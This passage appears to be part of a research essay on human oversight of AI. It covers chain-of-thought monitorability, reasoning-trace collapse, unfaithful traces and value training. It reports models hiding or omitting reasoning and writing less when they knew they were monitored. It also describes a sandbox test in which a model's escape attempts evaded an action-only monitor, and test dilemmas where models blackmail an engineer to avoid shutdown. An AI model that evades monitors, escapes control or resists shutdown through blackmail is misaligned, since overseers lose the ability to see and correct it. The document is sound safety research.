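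Hourly rates don't show how developers divide their spending among solutions, problems, criteria and corrections, and the workers often don't know. Managers on the Mercor project called the customer only "the client" and never explained what the data was for. The ideal answers may have been used as demonstrations, or only to help someone check the criteria.

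## What the evidence means for human oversight

Even if human-written reasoning no longer makes models more accurate, developers might still want it because a model trained on it might reason in a way people can follow and might pick up some of their values. If it does neither, people could stop writing demonstrations and judge the model's work instead. The evidence for all three possibilities is rather indirect, because models or programs wrote most of the text in the relevant experiments.

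### Do the best training texts make the best reading?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reading the system's reasoning traces is one way to find out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls this a promising but imperfect way to catch a model that intends to misbehave, and warns that it may be fragile.

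There would be no conflict if the traces that taught models best were also the easiest to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether they are, using questions about events that overlap in time. They fine-tuned four small models on correct answers paired with one of four kinds of trace: DeepSeek-R1's own, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterward, and short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. They also had 100 online participants, 25 for each kind, rate five examples on a scale of 1 to 5.

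| Rating | DeepSeek-R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

DeepSeek-R1's traces produced the most accurate student in three of the four cases, and participants found them the hardest to read. The program's traces were the easiest to read and among the worst for training.

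So a good training text can be unpleasant to read, but the experiment doesn't show that readability itself makes a text worse for training. The program's traces did little more than pick out the right facts, which left the student with less to learn. Participants rated how well they thought they understood a trace, but the experiment didn't test whether they could find a mistake in one. People wrote none of the four kinds of trace. It may also be possible to make traces somewhat more readable with little loss in performance, as DeepSeek found when it rewarded a model for keeping to one language.

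Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve the model and generating separate explanations for users. That seems reasonable for users who want to understand an answer, but it works poorly for oversight because the explanation can leave out what an overseer needs. In the Epoch AI test, Claude Fable 5's trace described its reruns much more openly than its final write-up did.

### How good answers can erase visible reasoning

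Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning traces can remove a model's visible reasoning altogether. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning trace. During training, they counted how often the models still wrote a valid trace, meaning one that was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer.

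For two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of valid traces on chemistry questions fell to 0% while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the training was going well.

The damage also spread to arithmetic. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for 60% of the problems and solved 98% of those, but its overall accuracy was 80%. Its accuracy a on the remaining problems follows from

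$$0.80 = 0.60 \times 0.98 + 0.40\,a, \qquad a \approx 0.53$$

The model could still reason well when it did so, but it had often stopped. (The problems without valid traces may also have been harder, so the missing traces needn't explain the whole difference.)

This happens because, when the trace section is empty in every training example, the model lowers its fine-tuning loss by leaving it empty too. Twist and colleagues tried masking, which drops the empty section from the loss so that the model isn't trained to reproduce it. Masking preserved many more traces in most cases, though the results varied by model. For Llama-R1-8B, 62% of chemistry traces stayed valid with masking, compared with 71% when the empty section was included without masking. Training on traces written by GPT-5-mini kept nearly all of Llama's traces valid, but left Olmo-3-7B with valid traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems.

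These are small models, and a frontier developer would probably mix in examples that contain reasoning traces. But the ideal answers that companies buy from experts often explain the answer to the reader without recording the expert's thinking. A careful expert could help make a model's reasoning less visible without writing anything wrong.

### Readable steps that don't support the answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A readable trace may not be a valid argument for the answer, and even a valid argument may not be faithful. Overseers mostly want faithful traces, but faithfulness is harder to test than readability or validity.

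In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested validity on artificial word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. In one, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (a part of the intestine). To find the number of organs in a manatee, the model should add the glands to the ilea. If it adds the number of manatees to the ilea instead, it still gets 39, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic won't notice that the step makes no sense.

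The researchers trained a small network from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces, and nothing in the training rewarded it for hiding anything. On problems of that length, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace. On problems with 23 operations, the model got 58% right, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

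They then trained other copies on damaged traces. A model trained on traces from unrelated problems still got 82% of the familiar problems right without ever writing a valid trace, but most of its successes were on short problems. On problems with 15 operations, its accuracy was about 20%, not much better than the 15% it could have got by always answering zero. This somewhat supports monitoring, since the model apparently needed relevant written steps once a problem was too long to solve internally.

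But the steps didn't have to be in a form a reader could check. When the researchers shuffled a tenth of the tokens in the training traces, the model's accuracy on the longest problems was 60%, slightly above the 58% with clean traces. Again, none of the model's traces was valid. The shuffled text presumably still contained most of the intermediate results.

Puduppully and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, and their network is tiny compared with a modern language model. But the first model learned only from valid, readable demonstrations, and its traces were still unreliable on harder problems. People who write demonstrations for a stronger model should expect to face the same problem, because the tasks where oversight matters most will often be harder than the ones they can demonstrate.

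### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Frontier models can increasingly solve problems without writing down the steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

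According to 凤凰网's account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving content out of their reasoning traces when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of such control as a safeguard, but that safeguard is now weaker.

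Models may also write differently when they expect their reasoning to be read. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one trace that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. It also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

Watching what a model does can't fully replace reading what it writes. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, where a monitor saw only actions, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

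OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing their reasoning down when their base models are better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what their traces contain. OpenAI notes that measuring either ability is an imperfect way to measure monitorability. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly chosen rewards as another cause of reduced monitorability.

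The result on model-generated data is only a weak argument for having people write the traces, because human-written traces might also increase a model's control, and nobody has enough of them to replace the model-generated ones. Better prediction of text is a larger obstacle. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a blog post, argues that every improvement in prediction tends to increase what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Developers want that improvement for other reasons, and a few thousand readable demonstrations at the end of training are unlikely to undo its effect.

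There may be a better remedy that needs no human writing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a problem x, a trace z and an output y is

$$I(z;y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

LeAct used the same difference to score explanations of a poker solver's moves. The training improved monitorability in all three models whose traces had become less informative after other training, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. A trace could score well just by stating the output in advance, so a high score means a reader can predict what the model will do. That is useful for stopping harmful actions, but it doesn't establish why the model took them.

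### Teaching values by giving reasons

The best evidence that written examples can change a model's values comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved on three tests. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

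| Training examples | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of its ethics and values | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 1% or less |
| The advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

Demonstrations of the right behavior had little effect by themselves, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped far more. The advice worked best, although it resembled the test least, and it needed only about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of dilemmas.

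Claude, not people, wrote these examples. It invented the situations, drafted the responses and then rewrote each response with a relevant part of its constitution in view. The last row of the table shows how much depended on that rewrite. The constitution is Anthropic's description of how it wants the model to think and behave, but it isn't purely human writing either. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

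People mainly contributed a statement of principles, which a model turned into thousands of examples. This approach suits a model stronger than its supervisors fairly well, because a person who can't do the model's work may still be able to write down that it shouldn't blackmail anyone, and why. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare Claude's examples with human-written ones, so it is unclear whether a person's explanations would have worked better or worse. The instructions that drew out the reasons may also have improved the responses in other ways. The reasons appeared in the answers, with extended thinking turned off, so the experiment provides little evidence about how such training affects reasoning traces.

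It is also unclear how far the better behavior extends. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

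Lindsey (2026) gives a less hopeful overall judgment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, seven months after the Anthropic experiments. The update describes the priorities of the company's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

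The two accounts are compatible. The experiments show that some training texts generalize better than others, while Lindsey is judging how well the whole effort has gone. That judgment isn't a measurement, but it draws on newer models. In one experiment, a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, which is a big improvement but still about one time in five.

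### Judging work instead of demonstrating it

Checking can be much easier than solving, because the checker looks at one answer instead of searching through many. A person who factors 8,051 by trying primes in order has to rule out 22 before reaching 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Judging solutions also avoids the limit on imitation, because people can often recognise a better solution than they could write.

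The advantage disappears for claims that something doesn't exist. One successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but to approve the program, a reviewer has to rule out every possible attack, which may take longer than writing the program did. Similarly, approving a proof requires ruling out any gaps, and approving a plan requires ruling out harmful side effects. Much of oversight consists of approvals like these, so the factoring example makes oversight look easier than it is.

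The answers that experts judge against can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists, with answers that were easy to verify but hard to guess. A leading expert would need about a day or less for a typical one. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and computing tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. It seemed at first to have failed several more, but when the organisers went back to the physicists, the physicists' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. The corrected solutions matched the model's answers.

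These specialists were writing about their own subjects, so the result is a strong reason not to assume that expert solutions are correct. It also shows that expert judgment is useful in review, because the physicists could recognise mistakes they had missed when writing once a conflicting answer led them to look again.

An uncorrected error of this kind would do harm in training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem whose answer key has a wrong sign. Seven attempts are right, and one has the same wrong sign as the key. Only that one is marked correct, so training makes the model more likely to repeat the expert's mistake. When a strong model confidently and repeatedly disagrees with the key, the developer should therefore have someone recheck the key before training on it.

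### What people still need to write, and what they need to judge

Physicists were still better than AI agents at choosing what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues observe that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has asked a good question about a theory and turned it into a solvable problem. In their experience, current agents are bad at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people would find dull. The researchers say this is their impression and others may not share it.

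Human ideas add less when a test already defines success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce known problems such as deception. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours for the same task. The agents' best methods outperformed the researchers', and starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help. The agents could repeatedly train a model and check its scores, which suits a task with a clear benchmark. But people had still decided that deception was a problem and built the tests for it.

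Taken together with the earlier evidence on weak supervisors and commissioned criteria, these results suggest roughly the following division of work.

| Oversight task | What people need to supply |
|---|---|
| Saying what a model should and shouldn't do | Writing: principles, with reasons |
| Defining good work where no program can check it | Writing: criteria and some difficult cases |
| Telling a model about a preference it can't infer | Writing or labels |
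| Seeing whether a model applied a principle as intended | Judgment of sampled cases |
| Settling a conflict between a model and an answer key | Judgment, with time to redo the work |
| Deciding which questions are worth pursuing | Judgment |
| Solving problems that a program can check | The problems and the checker, but few solutions |

Most of the writing in this table is about what people want, and little of it shows a model how to reason. But people may not foresee what follows from a principle they have written. When they don't, someone has to look at cases and revise the principle, so writing and judging can't be entirely separate jobs.

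### Shared errors and answers nobody can check

The physicists found their mistakes because the model's answers differed from theirs. If the model had made the same mistakes, its answers would have matched the answer key and nobody would have looked again. Chandra and colleagues note that some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes it a little more likely that a contributor and the model make the same mistake.

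Suppose an expert and a model each answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about ten questions, and often with different answers. If half of each one's errors come from a misconception they share, they will agree on 50 wrong answers. Even a perfect review of every disagreement would miss those 50.

Rechecking a random sample of the agreed answers is a partial solution. There would be about 900 of them here, and a sample of 50 would have a 94% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. But the person rechecking them must not share the misconception. A second expert from the same field may well have it too, so a different method would be better, such as a numerical simulation to check an algebraic derivation.

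Model judges have the same problem with other models. When Kutasov and colleagues used scores from Anthropic's preference model to select training examples, the resulting Claude model behaved worse than when they used a simpler filter. They think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging how to behave in these situations. Model graders also gave the Nemotron system too many points on the two olympiad problems it couldn't solve.

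On some tasks, neither human demonstrations nor human judgment helps. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets errors through. If nobody can do the task, nobody can demonstrate it, and if no reader can tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, more human labels would only make the model better at predicting what people find convincing.

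Lindsey argues for techniques that inspect a model's internal activity directly, partly because models now leave more of their thinking unwritten. These techniques could reveal a conflict between what a model represents and what it writes, as the classifiers did for the chess model that represented threats it failed to answer. They wouldn't reveal a mistake that appears in both. Researchers also need cases with known answers to test whether such a technique works, and people lack these for the hardest tasks.

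Overseers can measure how good a judge is by planting errors in otherwise sound work and counting how many the judge finds. This works for both human and model judges, and doesn't require anyone to solve a new problem. But people can plant only the errors they can think of, so a judge that catches all of them may still miss the errors a stronger model would make.
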